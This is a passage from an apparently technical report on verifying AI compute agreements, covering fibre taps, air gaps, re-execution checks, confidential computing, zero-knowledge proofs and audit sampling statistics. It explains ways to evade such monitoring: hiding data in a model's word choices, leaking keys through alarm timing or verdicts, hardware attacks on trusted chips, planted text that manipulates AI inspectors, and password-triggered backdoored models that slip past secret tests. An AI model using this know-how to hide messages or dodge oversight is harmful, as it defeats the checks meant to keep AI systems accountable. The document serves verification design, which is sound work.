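### Air gaps, one-way links and alarms

The comparisons work only if data can leave the device solely through the fibre, so the operator also has to cut the device off from everything else. An air-gapped device has no internet connection, and no cable or radio link to the outside except those that both sides watch. Without an internet connection, the verifier can't send a thousand taps a shutdown command at the same moment. The hash fibre can also be strictly one-way, but then nobody can repair the device's software remotely. This is easier to accept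 if the device's logic is simple and fixed.

Some information has to travel inwards, because the verifier must tell the trusted cluster which hashes it wants to challenge. The draft system overview proposes a data diode for this, a link that passes signals in one direction only. Only the sending end has a laser, only the receiving end has a light detector, and an optical part between them blocks light that travels backwards. The operator watches both ends through splitters, and any light in the wrong direction is a sign of tampering.

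An air gap doesn't stop every leak, because electronics also give off radio waves, sound and heat and cause small disturbances on their power cables. The draft system overview ranks radio and power lines as the fastest of these channels. Metal enclosures and power-line filters weaken the signals, and jammers mask them with noise. According to the draft, reducing such leaks to below about a thousand bits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. Stealing a model at that rate would take too long, but a cryptographic key could still leak. The rules therefore have to be much stricter around the trusted cluster, where the verifier's own machines handle weights and customer data and a leak of a few bits may matter. The cluster may fill only three racks, so heavy shielding is more affordable there than across the whole data centre. Power filters built to military standards are mostly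 assembled and tested by hand.

Sensors that look for break-ins or suspicious radio signals need to send only an alarm, but the timing of an alarm can also convey information. If a sensor rigged to leak secrets can send a false alarm at any second of the day, the timing can convey about 16 bits, which is more than enough for one of the 1,000 silo numbers. If the operator's equipment releases alarms only on the hour, the timing conveys fewer than 5 bits, but the verifier may learn of a real break-in up to an hour late.

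### Averaging power readings

A power meter can't send only hashes, because the verifier needs the readings themselves to estimate how much computing took place. The operator can instead limit how often the meter reports. If a meter takes 1,000 readings per second but reports only their average every 15 minutes, the verifier gets one number instead of 900,000.

Averaging hides brief events well. If the chips draw an extra 100 watts for a thousandth of a second while they process part of a key, the 15-minute average rises by about a ten-thousandth of a watt. Averaging gives less protection against planted software that sends signals slowly. Software that could set the cluster's power to any of 16 levels every 15 minutes would send 4 bits in each report and 384 bits in a day's 96 reports, more than enough for a key. However, an operator should notice if its whole cluster keeps speeding up and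 slowing down for no apparent reason.

The operator also has to check the averages, which is harder than checking hashes. It can install its own meter beside the verifier's, but even two untampered meters never agree exactly. If the verifier's meter reports 92.3471 megawatts and the operator's shows 92.3468, the operator can't tell whether the last digits are measurement error or stolen data. Rounding every report to the nearest megawatt removes those digits. An electrical filter in front of the meter could also smooth out rapid changes before any digital part measured them, and both sides could inspect the filter much more easily than a chip.

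Averaging power readings over 15 minutes makes training harder to distinguish from other work. Suppose that during training the accelerators compute for 8 seconds at 100 megawatts and then exchange results for 2 seconds at 60 megawatts. The 15-minute average is 92 megawatts, the same as for a cluster that answers customers' queries at a steady 92. The verifier can still add up the total energy and notice that a declared 60-day job ran for 80 days, but it can't see the 10-second cycle. One-second averages would preserve this cycle and still cut the number of readings by a factor of 1,000. However, a rival could learn much more from them about what kind of work the cluster does and when, so the parties have to negotiate the interval.

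### What the verifier gives up

When the equipment sends out only hashes, the verifier holds a long list of fingerprints that it can't read or search. If a whistleblower reports that the operator ran a forbidden model last March, the verifier can ask the operator to produce the data behind the hashes from March, provided the operator still has it.

The operator has to keep that data exactly as it was sent, along with the keys to any encrypted internal links. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs answering customers at full speed would produce at most 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). Hard drives to store this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. The real volume should be far smaller, since the estimate assumes 200 bytes of formatting around each token and no compression. Storage is therefore affordable,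 but the verifier has to rely on the operator, the party under suspicion, to preserve the evidence.

The hashes also can't show whether the payload contains a hidden message. The warden cleans headers and timing but doesn't change the model's answers, so an operator can encode secrets in the model's choice of words. Re-execution catches most of this, but it has to tolerate small differences between runs, and within that tolerance an operator can hide about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, this comes to 40 million bits per second, enough to send out a terabyte in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and the operator manipulates every answer. Cankaya and colleagues still describe this channel as orders of magnitude larger than all the others they examined. Closing it depends on more exact re-execution,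 which the next section covers. The researchers set no limit on hidden messages coming into the data centre, because customers' requests can contain almost anything.

If the only taps are on the outer links, the verifier sees the results leaving the building but cannot directly see the computation that produced them. An operator that trains a secret model and wants to use it elsewhere has to get about a terabyte of weights past the taps. It could instead run the model in the same building and send out only the answers. Cankaya guesses that about 100 bits per second of hidden traffic might get through well-guarded outer links, presumably assuming that data can no longer be hidden in the model's answers. At that rate, sending the weights would take more than 2,500 years, but the operator could still send about a megabyte a day, enough for a long intelligence report or the plans for a cyberattack.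 Cankaya calls this rate the most important unknown in deciding whether outer taps are enough.

### Taps inside the cluster

Deeper taps would show more of the computation. A data centre can divide its accelerators into pods of a few hundred and tap the link to each pod. The heaviest traffic stays inside the pod, and the tap captures the requests, the answers and the files that the operator loads. This works well for inference (running a finished model), because a few hundred accelerators are enough. A large training run needs many pods, so the verifier has to tap the fast links between them or place the taps at the edge of the whole cluster.

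Cankaya considers taps on the storage network the best next step after the outer links. They would show which data and models the machines load and when they save their progress, for an estimated 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the data centre's cost. Taps on the optical part of the network between accelerators would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. That network carries too much data to record in full, so the taps would sample links at random, without the operator knowing which ones. They would also have to be passive, because a warden that delayed every packet would slow the computation. They therefore would not block or disrupt any hidden signals between machines.

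Hash-only output is hard to combine with sampling. The operator can't store everything that crosses these links, and if it repeats the computation later, the result may differ in a few bits and no longer match the hash. Cankaya suggests that the taps themselves might store the sampled data. A device that the verifier relies on would then hold pieces of the operator's computation in its memory, so the operator would have to control where that memory goes as carefully as it controls the hash fibre.

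Some of the physical links are also hard to tap. Many shorter links use multimode fibre, an inexpensive type with a wide core. Tapping a link with a splitter weakens the signal, and no suitable amplifier exists for the wavelength these links use, so the operator might have to replace its optical equipment first. The industry is moving to single-mode fibre, which is easier to tap, but it is unclear whether the fastest links can tolerate the loss of light.

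Cables inside the racks are often copper, which can't be split passively. A tap on a copper cable has to read the signal and send it again, which adds about 60 nanoseconds with today's chips, and the chip's maker would have to add an output for the copy. Cankaya expects at least a year of development before anyone could manufacture such taps. Nvidia already connects 72 GPUs with copper in a single rack and plans larger groups. Google joins more than 9,000 of its accelerators into one pod, so a leading training run could finish without any data crossing a tap placed between pods.

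Another approach is to restrict the inner links without recording what they carry. Training a large model requires very fast connections among many accelerators, while inference can run on small groups, so capping the speed between groups could block training but still allow inference for customers. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI accelerators in which such caps separated training from inference. It also reports that Amodo has built a prototype that uses programmable network cards to limit each server tray's traffic. A device that only caps speed does not need to report on the traffic, so the operator could deny it any outgoing link. It would still sit in the data path, where a hidden fault could slow or stop the machines.

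## Analysing the evidence without releasing it

A list of hashes proves nothing until somebody examines the data behind some of them. The operator has that data but won't let the verifier read it, so computers have to examine it and release little more than a verdict. The verifier has to be able to trust the verdict, and the operator has to be sure that nothing else gets out.

### One challenge from request to release

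*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how a single challenge passes through such a system. In the example of the customer who asked for a summary of a contract, the verifier picks a hash that covers the customer's traffic and sends the challenge to the analysis computers over a one-way link. The operator then delivers the raw traffic and the matching entry from its manifest, a log stating what each stretch of traffic contained. It also provides the model and the details needed to repeat the computation, such as the chip type and software versions.

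If the data is missing or doesn't match the commitment, the operator fails the challenge. If it matches, the computers reassemble the packets into the customer's request and the model's answer, and check these against their description in the manifest. A false label gains the operator very little, since the computers can compare it with the real data.

Next, the computers run the model on the request. If their answer differs from the operator's, the operator may have lied about what it ran, but it may also have recorded the wrong software version, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the answers match, the computers have confirmed how the operator produced its answer, but they still have to check whether the agreement allowed that computation.

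For some rules this last check is simple. If the operator may run only approved models, the computers hash the model and check the hash against the approved list. Deciding whether somebody used an approved model for a banned purpose, such as fraud, takes judgement, and the draft suggests giving that job to AI inspectors. In one existing protocol, Agentic Witnessing, a language model reads private files and answers only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer reveals at most two bits. However, the files may contain text written to manipulate the inspector, such as a sentence telling it to answer "true".

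AI inspectors will also make unintentional mistakes, and two readers of the draft objected that the inspectors would raise too many false alarms. Anthropic already studies how customers use its models with a comparable system, Clio, which gives staff high-level summaries. Anthropic has deliberately not connected Clio to automatic enforcement.

If the computers find nothing wrong, they release only the hashes that the verifier asked about, to signal that the matching data passed. If they find a violation, they can identify the hashes of the suspicious data. The verifier never receives the contract, the summary or the model. The verifier can also have the same records checked again years later with better programs, as long as the operator still has them. An operator that wants to cheat must therefore guess what future inspectors will be able to detect.

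### Why re-execution is inexact

The same model can give different answers to the same request, because computers round the numbers they add and the order of addition affects the rounding. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits rounds 100.4 down to 100, so if it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, it still has 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then it rounds 100.8 up to 101. AI chips add thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software, how the operator has split the model between chips, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips process together.

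The rounding differences are usually too small to matter. But a language model generates text by scoring every possible next token, and if "large" and "big" have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one it outputs. The rest of the answer may then change too.

To stop one swapped word from spoiling the rest of the comparison, a checker can feed the recorded answer back into the model and test, at each token, whether the model would have chosen that token given the recorded text before it. Models choose tokens partly at random, but the software derives its random choices from a starting number called the seed. If the operator has to declare the seed, it can't blame an odd choice of words on chance.

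Karvonen and colleagues combined these ideas in *DiFR* (2025). They tested whether their method could detect a company secretly running a cheaper version of a model, with its weights rounded to 4 bits. Given 300 tokens of output, the method separated the rounded version from the real one with an AUC above 0.999. This means that, given one honest and one dishonest sample, it rates the dishonest one as more suspicious at least 999 times in 1,000. When the company also had to supply compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, two tokens were enough. AUC measures how well the method ranks samples, so the parties would still have to decide how suspicious a sample must be before they treat it as a violation.

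In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg and colleagues study the hidden messages described in the previous section, where an operator encodes secrets in a model's choice of words. They report that on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, their checks cut the amount of data an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of what it would otherwise be, so a theft that would have taken a day would take more than 200. A free choice among 150,000 tokens can carry about 17 bits, and 0.5 per cent of that is just under 0.1 bits, which is consistent with the 0.1 bits per token that Cankaya and colleagues use for their worst case.

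The false-positive rate in that experiment was 0.01 per cent, or one false alarm in 10,000. This is very low for a laboratory test, but according to the draft, a full system would screen millions of workloads a day. At that rate, a million checks would wrongly flag about 100 honest results. The largest models also run on far more chips than the models in the experiment, so their error rate may differ.

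#### Replaying the exact arithmetic

Cankaya, who wrote the draft, wants to remove the tolerance. If the operator records everything that affects the order of addition, a checker can repeat the arithmetic exactly, and any difference becomes suspicious. Most of these details rarely change. Only the batch size varies from moment to moment, and it is a single whole number. The checker can use a different type of chip, because software can imitate the original order. Cankaya has shown this for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, with a program that he describes as a proof of concept and has not optimised for speed.

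One reader of the draft replied that exact replay would restrict everything the operator runs, because a single unpredictable component in the mathematical libraries, communication software or data pipeline would stop the replay from matching the original, and any update might introduce one. The reader expected these restrictions to push both honest and forbidden work onto unmonitored hardware. Cankaya answered that results are normally repeatable under fixed conditions, and that the inference code for DeepSeek's V4 model gives the same output at any batch size. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training.

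Training is harder to check because each step changes the weights that the next step starts from. To repeat a step from the middle of a two-month run, the checker needs a copy of the weights from just before it. Saving the weights regularly would make this possible, but the step may have used thousands of chips at once. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

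### Five ways to run the analysis

Each of these checks needs a computer that can read the operator's data. Researchers have proposed several ways to provide one, as well as an alternative in which the operator supplies a mathematical proof.

| Arrangement | Who could spy | Who could cheat | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted cluster | The verifier, through its own machines | The operator, by tampering with machines on its premises | Both sides' security still to be developed |
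| Computers that must agree | The verifier, through deliberate faults or stray signals | Anyone who can compromise all the computers at once | Parts demonstrated, no complete system known |
| Neutral data centre | The host state, or either party if it gets past the guards | The same parties, by altering the machines | Could be built, but has no proven security design |
| Confidential computing | Whoever has physical access, or the chip's maker | Whoever obtains the chip's signing key | On sale, but broken several times |
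| Zero-knowledge proof | Hardly anyone, though the model's structure is usually public | The operator, by leaving work out of the proof | Demonstrated on mid-sized models, very slow |

### A trusted cluster on the operator's premises

In Baker and colleagues' version of the trusted cluster, the operator must assume that the verifier's machines would leak everything they read if they could, so the operator's protection depends on the enclosure and the controls over what leaves it. The verifier has to worry that the operator will gain access to the machines, which stay in the operator's building for years. Baker and colleagues list building small clusters that both sides can physically secure as one of the remaining tasks.

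They also point out a risk in repeating the operator's work on the same type of chip, which is the most direct method. The operator's country may have made the chip, and a hidden function in it could make it confirm false results. The verifier could have the operator convert its code to run on the verifier's own hardware. It could also model how the chip should behave and compare the model with physical measurements. As a last resort, it could imitate the chip in software, but one specialist told Baker and colleagues that this takes roughly 10,000 times as much computing as the original work, so a second of work would take almost three hours. Cankaya's program has an easier task because it reproduces only the order of the additions.

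If the verifier uses the operator's type of chip, it can surround the chip with processors and network parts from suppliers it trusts. A replica of one pod is enough for much of the work, so the verifier doesn't need to copy the whole data centre.

Cankaya also suggests keeping the expected answer from the fast but untrusted machine that reruns the calculation. A small computer that the verifier trusts sends this machine the model and the request, but not the answer that the operator claims to have produced. A rigged machine that had this answer could simply repeat it, but without it the machine has to do the calculation. The small computer then compares the two answers, a task simple enough for hardware that specialists can examine thoroughly. This wouldn't help if the operator's chips and the untrusted machine's chips had the same hidden trigger, because both might then produce the same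 false answer.

### Computers that must agree

If an operator relies only on an enclosure, the enclosure has to stop every leak. Cankaya's design adds other computers that check everything the verifier's computer tries to send. Two computers, one trusted by each side, would be enough, but the draft recommends at least three, with the third trusted by an outside party. Each belongs to a small cluster with its own air gap inside the operator's data centre. Optical splitters feed the same data to all of them, and a result leaves only if they agree.

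If the verifier's computer adds part of an encryption key to its verdict, the output won't match that of the operator's computer, which has done the same analysis, so nothing is released. The operator's computer can't clear a guilty operator either, because the verifier's computer would produce a different verdict. It can only block the result, which triggers an investigation. A third computer presumably makes it easier to tell which machine is at fault.

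This protection fails if an attacker can use the same flaw in every computer. The parties therefore need chips from different suppliers and software from different teams, yet all the computers have to reach the same result. Agreement is manageable when the result is a hash or a "pass", but harder with AI inspectors, because one may answer "true" and another "unsure" about the same file even if nobody has tampered with either.

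Engineers have built parts of such a system. TrustGuard places a small checking chip between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The chip repeats the processor's arithmetic and lets data out only if the results agree. The prototype took 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough that a mathematical proof of its correctness is realistic. Aircraft, trains and spacecraft also use several computers that compare their results, but mainly to catch faults rather than attacks by a rival state.

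The design does not yet specify how to secure the device that sends the data into the optical fibre before the splitters copy it. The operator also has to decide how many of these facilities it wants. If every data centre has one, no sensitive data has to leave the site, even encrypted. But each facility is another room full of the verifier's machines, and a single badly guarded one could leak a model.

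### A data centre on neutral ground

Harack and colleagues propose moving the analysis to a data centre run by a neutral institution, ideally in a country not close to either side. Both parties would inspect and monitor it, and in normal operation nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. The operator would send its data there encrypted.

This removes the advantage of owning the building, but it brings in a host state that could seize the facility by force. Harack and colleagues suggest that each party might keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device inside. A party could use that right to destroy evidence against itself, although everyone would see that it had done so. The host could also threaten to close the facility to extract concessions, so Harack and colleagues suggest building several in different countries, which would also allow a second opinion on a disputed result.

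Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that construction of these data centres could plausibly begin at once, but that the security problems had no publicly known robust solution. Those problems are harder when two rivals inspect the site. For example, an air gap would protect the data, but the parties also need to watch the building from outside, so surveillance images must be sent out. If the surveillance equipment is kept behind the air gap too, somebody has to check that nobody has tampered with it. Harack and colleagues call the feasibility of these data centres a major crux for AI verification because several of their proposals depend on them.

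An army may be reluctant to send its most valuable model abroad, even encrypted. A spy who intercepts a copy today could read it in a few decades if quantum computers break the encryption, although newer encryption methods should resist this. Cankaya's arrangement avoids sending the model abroad, but it puts the verifier's machines on the operator's premises. That seems easier to accept for military models. For commercial models, a few well-guarded neutral sites might be cheaper than an analysis room in every data centre.

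### Confidential computing

The previous arrangements all depend on somebody guarding a room, whereas confidential computing relies on the chip. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key, which the chip uses to sign a statement, called an attestation, about what it is and which program it has loaded. Both parties read the program beforehand. Once the attestation confirms that the chip has loaded this program and nothing else, the operator sends its model and the verifier sends its tests, both encrypted. The chip decrypts them inside its protected area, and the parties receive only the result.

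This arrangement is the quickest to set up because customers can already buy chips with these features. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, described the existing tools as a patchwork. He proposed extending them to whole data centres and combining them with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can check. He said this would take more research and precise standards, since governments can't easily write an agreement about an undefined property.

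The protection has failed several times since then. In the TEE.Fail attack of October 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000. They placed a circuit board between a processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same text, so they could recognise repeated values and work out secret keys. With a stolen signing key, an attacker can forge attestations, including ones that falsely show an Nvidia GPU to be in its protected mode.

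Battering RAM, another attack published that autumn, used a $50 circuit board to break the protection of Intel and AMD processors that use an older type of memory. StackWarp, which researchers at the German security institute CISPA disclosed in January 2026, needed only software. It let whoever controlled an AMD server interfere with a protected program, and AMD issued a fix. The power attack PowerHooK followed in August.

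Intel and AMD have said that the technology is not meant to withstand physical attacks such as TEE.Fail. That limit is reasonable for a bank renting servers from a cloud company, because the company has little reason to tamper with its own machines. In arms control, the party under suspicion owns the data centre and may have a reason to tamper. A successful attack could let it forge an attestation that a machine ran the agreed test when it ran something else, or read the protected memory and copy the verifier's secret tests.

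Harack and colleagues anticipated part of this, writing that unrestricted physical access undermines all hardware-based controls when the attacker is a great power. They note that only the computers that do the analysis strictly need confidential computing, and recommend that both parties monitor these machines. An attacker would then have to get a circuit board past the other side's cameras. Cankaya is more sceptical and does not rely on confidential computing at all, because a state would have to trust a commercial chip maker to resist both its own government and foreign ones. After the attacks of 2025 and 2026, confidential computing is better treated as a supplement to physical security than as a replacement for it.

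### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the operator do the whole analysis itself. It convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret information that makes it true. For example, the operator could prove that it knows weights that match an approved hash and produce the committed answer from the committed request. In general, the operator proves that it knows a secret *w* such that *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*, where *C* is an agreed computation, *x* is public data and *y* is the result. The verifier checks the proof on its own computer, so it doesn't need a device near the weights.

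The operator has almost no chance of producing a valid proof of a false statement, but it can leave some computations out of what it proves. A proof that one answer came from an approved model does not show what the other chips were doing at the time. The verifier therefore still needs taps or other equipment to commit the operator to a complete record.

The main obstacle is the amount of computing that proofs require. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 GPU to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. The same GPU could do the processing itself in well under a second. Proof time grew more slowly than model size. If that trend continued, which nobody has shown, a model 100 times as large would need ten times as long, or more than two hours. An earlier system, ZKML, needed about an hour on 128 processor cores and a terabyte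 of memory for a model with only 81 million parameters.

These proofs also work with whole numbers, while AI chips work with rounded decimals, so a proof may confirm a slightly different calculation from the one the operator ran. Reproducing the chip's exact order of addition inside a proof is an unsolved problem and would slow the proof down further. The usual methods also reveal the model's structure, such as its number of layers, which a company may want to keep secret. Researchers have hidden the structure for one type of network used mainly on images, but the draft records no such result for language models.

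Harack and colleagues doubt that zero-knowledge proofs can answer most questions about AI rules, and they considered the method impractical at scale in 2025. Cankaya treats it as a backup that may become the better choice, since a verifier that checks only a small sample needs relatively few proofs. The method suits exact questions, such as whether an approved model produced a given answer. To prove what an AI inspector concluded about that answer, the operator would also have to prove the inspector's computation.

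### Tests that the operator can't see

Checking where an answer came from requires no secret material from the verifier except the choice of which answer to check, but testing what a model can do requires secret questions. Suppose an agreement bans models that can help amateurs make chemical weapons, and the verifier has written 500 questions to find out whether a model can. If the operator sees the questions in advance, it can train the model to fail those specific questions, but if it doesn't see them, it can't be sure that they are about chemistry.

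Harack and colleagues give an example of how a verifier could use a hidden test to spy. The verifier might show the operator's model pictures of vehicles in a certain camouflage pattern and learn whether the operator's military systems can recognise it. Tests of the code that trains the models carry a similar risk. If the verifier asks whether the operator uses a particular technique, even a "no" reveals something about the operator's methods, and the answers to a long series of such questions would reveal a lot.

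One proposal would split the system into an open part and a secret part. Anyone could examine the computers, the testing software and the format of the results, and outsiders could earn rewards for finding flaws. The test questions would stay private.

The split works well against a test designed to smuggle out data, because the open software limits every result to a "pass" or a "fail". It works less well against improper questions, because the questions are in the secret part and even a single overall verdict can reveal the answer to one of them. For example, if a model passes by giving fewer than 50 dangerous answers, the verifier could include 49 questions that every model answers in a way that counts as dangerous, one question about camouflage, and 450 harmless ones. Whether the model passes would then depend only on its answer to the camouflage question.

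Somebody other than the operator therefore has to examine the questions. Harack and colleagues suggest using assessors from neutral states, or comparing the results with those of tests that other countries have written. They also suggest checking the questions with a program. The verifier would first commit to its questions by handing over a hash of them, so that it could not rewrite them to fool the program. Only then would the operator reveal the program, which checks whether the questions are all about chemistry. The verifier would then know how the program works, so the operator would need a new one next time.

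The operator's checking program also reads secret material, so the verifier will want to check that program too, and so on indefinitely. Harack and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a robust solution to later work. They would let the operator refuse a test, assuming that refusing a reasonable one would look suspicious. But other countries can't judge whether a secret test was reasonable unless somebody they trust has read it. The split therefore seems workable only with neutral readers, few tests, and topics agreed in advance.

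Secret questions can still miss a hidden ability. An operator could train a model to behave harmlessly unless a request contains a password, and a list of questions is unlikely to include that password. Harack and colleagues hope that examining the training code and data would reveal the hidden ability, but they are unsure whether even skilled people with full access would find it. Checks of real traffic may work better. If the operator uses the hidden ability on monitored machines, the request with the password passes through a tap. If the verifier happens to challenge that request, re-execution will reproduce the dangerous answer.

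### What analysts can't do

The verifier's analysts can query the data only with programs that both sides have approved beforehand. This stops them from following a hunch as an analyst at an intelligence agency can, for example from an odd file name to a folder and then to a list of people to investigate. They also have to write each program without seeing the files it will examine. If it fails because the operator uses an unusual file format, they may learn only that there was an error.

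Harack and colleagues would sometimes let people look at the data when programs can't settle a question. The operator would approve what an assessor may see inside a guarded building, and the assessor would send out one bit per judgement. They mention doing this by raising a flag visible to both sides from far outside the building. Governments already examine source code from Microsoft and Huawei in tightly controlled rooms, but those companies are trying to win customers rather than satisfy a military rival.

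Human assessors can't have their memories wiped as a computer can. Harack and colleagues discuss banning assessors from working for governments or leading AI companies for some years after their service. In an extreme case, assessors might have to live and work in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations. They suggest that assessors see the most sensitive material early in their service and spend the isolation period on less sensitive cases. A person also can't learn much by looking at billions of weights, so human judgement is more useful for short documents, such as an operator's plan for using a model.

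The extra computing depends mostly on how the computers repeat the work. Suppose the verifier checks one answer in 100,000 on three computers. If each repeats the work as efficiently as the original machines, the checks add 0.003 per cent to the operator's computing. If imitating the original arithmetic takes 100 times as much computing, they add 0.3 per cent. Imitating a whole chip, which takes 10,000 times as much, would add 30 per cent. Cankaya expects that governments and companies will accept a verification system only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. To cut 30 per cent to 1 per cent, the verifier would have to check only one answer in 3 million.

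## Deciding how much to sample and disclose

A verifier's chance of catching a cheat depends on how many records it checks, and hardly at all on what share of the total they make up. Even a verifier that checks one answer in 3 million may therefore have a good chance if it checks enough records. The two sides can also estimate roughly how much each restriction would reduce that chance.

Nuclear inspectors have worked with such numbers since the 1970s. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group to the IAEA identified four quantities to set: how much missing material matters, how soon inspectors should detect the loss, how likely they should be to detect it, and how often they may raise a false alarm. An AI agreement would need to set the same four quantities for computing instead of uranium.

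### The detection formula

Take an invented data centre with 100,000 accelerators, each as fast as an Nvidia H100 and busy all year. The operator divides the work into records that each cover one hour on one accelerator, which makes 876 million records a year, and gives the verifier a hash of each. Assume also that:

- every computation in the building produces a record
- the verifier picks records at random, and the operator can't predict which
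- the operator has kept the data and answers every challenge
- a false record always fails the check, and an honest one always passes

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the records is false. A single random challenge lands on an honest record with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *k* challenges all land on honest records is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

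1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Strictly speaking, each challenge leaves one record fewer to choose from, but with 876 million records this makes no visible difference.

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 challenges when 0.1 per cent of the records are false. The chance that every challenge misses the false records is 0.999^3,200, or about 0.04, so the verifier has a 96 per cent chance of catching the operator.

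The sample doesn't have to grow with the total, as with the taps drawn for teardown. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes spot checks for commercial AI services, gives an example in which 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation are false and checking ten gives a 65 per cent chance of detection. Those ten are 1 per cent of the total, while the 3,200 challenges in the invented data centre cover only one record in 274,000.

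### A cap of 300 challenges

An operator may want to limit the number of challenges to keep customer data away from the verifier's machines, though this does little to protect the model. Checking also takes time. A cluster of 200 accelerators could repeat 3,200 accelerator-hours of work in 16 hours if it were as efficient as the original machines, but it would need more than two months if imitating the original arithmetic took 100 times as much computing.

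If the operator allows only 300 challenges, the chance of catching 0.1 per cent misreporting falls from 96 to 26 per cent, but the chance of catching 1 per cent misreporting is still 95 per cent.

| Challenges | Chance of catching 0.1% misreporting | Chance of catching 1% misreporting | Smallest share found with 95% confidence | That share in accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 26% | about 10% | 10,000 |
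| 300 | 26% | 95% | about 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,200 | 96% | over 99.9% | about 0.09% | 94 |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | about 0.01% | 10 |

The fourth column gives the smallest share of false records that the verifier finds with 95 per cent confidence, which is about 3/*k*. This is the share *p* at which the chance of missing every false record, (1 − *p*)^*k*, is 5 per cent. When *p* is small, this chance is close to *e*^(−*kp*), which equals 5 per cent when *kp* is about 3. Detecting a share one-tenth as large therefore takes ten times as many challenges.

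The verifier can make up for the cap by repeating the audit. Twelve monthly audits of 300 challenges add up to 3,600, which brings the chance of catching 0.1 per cent misreporting back to about 97 per cent, but detection takes longer. A single audit of 3,200 challenges would probably expose the cheating in the first month, whereas the capped audits take ten months to reach a 95 per cent chance of detection. An operator that needs only two months for a secret project faces two capped audits, with a combined 45 per cent chance of detection.

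Compressing the secret work into less time doesn't help the operator. If it puts a year's false records into one month, they make up 1.2 per cent of that month's records, and the single audit of that month has a 97 per cent chance of finding one. Spreading the work out doesn't help much either. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed inspecting randomly chosen chips for stored traces of forbidden training. He calculated that an operator that uses fewer chips for longer improves its chance of escaping detection by less than 5 per cent, because the verifier then samples each chip more often.

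### When 100 accelerators matter

If every record covers the same amount of computing, 0.1 per cent of the year's computing is equivalent to 100 accelerators running all year, or the entire data centre running for just under nine hours. Whether that much computing is worth catching depends on what the agreement forbids.

Baker and colleagues focus on activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so 100 accelerators would fall below their threshold. They warn that methods based on random sampling may struggle to tell small violations from statistical noise. But Shavit calculates that 82 H100s working at full speed for a year could train a model on the scale of PaLM, a leading Google model from 2022.

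At full speed, 100 H100s perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that cap training, one at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Only the strictest would forbid a training run of that size. A single audit of 300 challenges a year is weaker, because it can easily miss several hundred accelerators, and about 320 are enough to exceed 10^25 operations in a year. To exceed 10^27 in a year, the operator would have to divert almost a third of the data centre, and eight random challenges would then have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false record.

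Small amounts of computing matter more when the operator already has a powerful model. The strictest of the four proposals also bans further training of an existing model beyond 10^23 operations, which 100 H100s could reach in 12 days. The same accelerators could also run a forbidden model. At 2,000 tokens per second each, they would produce 17 billion tokens a day, enough for a large hacking campaign. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that AI research also requires relatively few chips. A cap of 300 a year therefore suits an agreement about the largest training runs much better than one that restricts research or the use of finished models.

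Several data centres could also each contribute a little to a shared project. If ten of them divert 100 accelerators each, any one capped audit has only a 26 per cent chance of detecting it, but there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the ten audits will. Shavit therefore suggests that an international verifier treat all operators as one large stockpile, which works only if the verifier audits all of them.

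### How much the verdicts reveal

A cap limits how much goes into the analysis. The operator also has to decide how much may come out.

| What the verifier receives after 3,200 challenges | Most it can carry | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict on every record | 3,200 bits | Which records failed |
| The number of failures | 12 bits | How many failed |
| One of four ranges, such as "8 to 30 failures" | 2 bits | Roughly how many failed |
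| One verdict on the whole audit | 1 bit | Whether failures exceeded an agreed limit |

A rigged analysis computer could in principle send 12 complete encryption keys through 3,200 separate verdicts, but it would have to fail about half the records, and the operator would notice at once. It could send a smaller message by choosing which few records to fail. There are about 5.5 billion ways to pick up to three records out of 3,200, so up to three false failures can carry about 32 bits, and eight audits could carry a key. This channel closes if a computer that the operator trusts has to confirm each failure. Baker and colleagues add that an operator that knows the tests can predict some of the results, and can then check the output's content as well as its length.

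A single pass-or-fail verdict removes almost all of this risk, but the verifier can't tell from it whether one record failed or a thousand. One failure could be a faulty chip, while a thousand would suggest that a third of the data centre is doing something else. Two bits would be enough to distinguish these cases, so limiting the verdict to one bit seems to give the operator very little extra protection.

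The computers can also combine the evidence before they release anything. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* describes how the IAEA compares each sampled item with the operator's declaration and investigates if the difference exceeds a threshold. It also examines plans that add a statistic for a group of items. An operator that hid a little data in every answer might keep each record below the threshold, but the differences could look suspicious when added up across 3,200 records. Reporting the combined result as a "pass" or "fail" would still take only one bit.

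### When honest records fail

Re-execution is not exact, so some honest records will fail. If 0.1 per cent do, a verifier making 3,200 challenges should expect about three failures from an honest operator. With perfect checks, cheating on 0.1 per cent of records would also produce about three failures, so the verifier can't tell from three failures whether the operator cheated.

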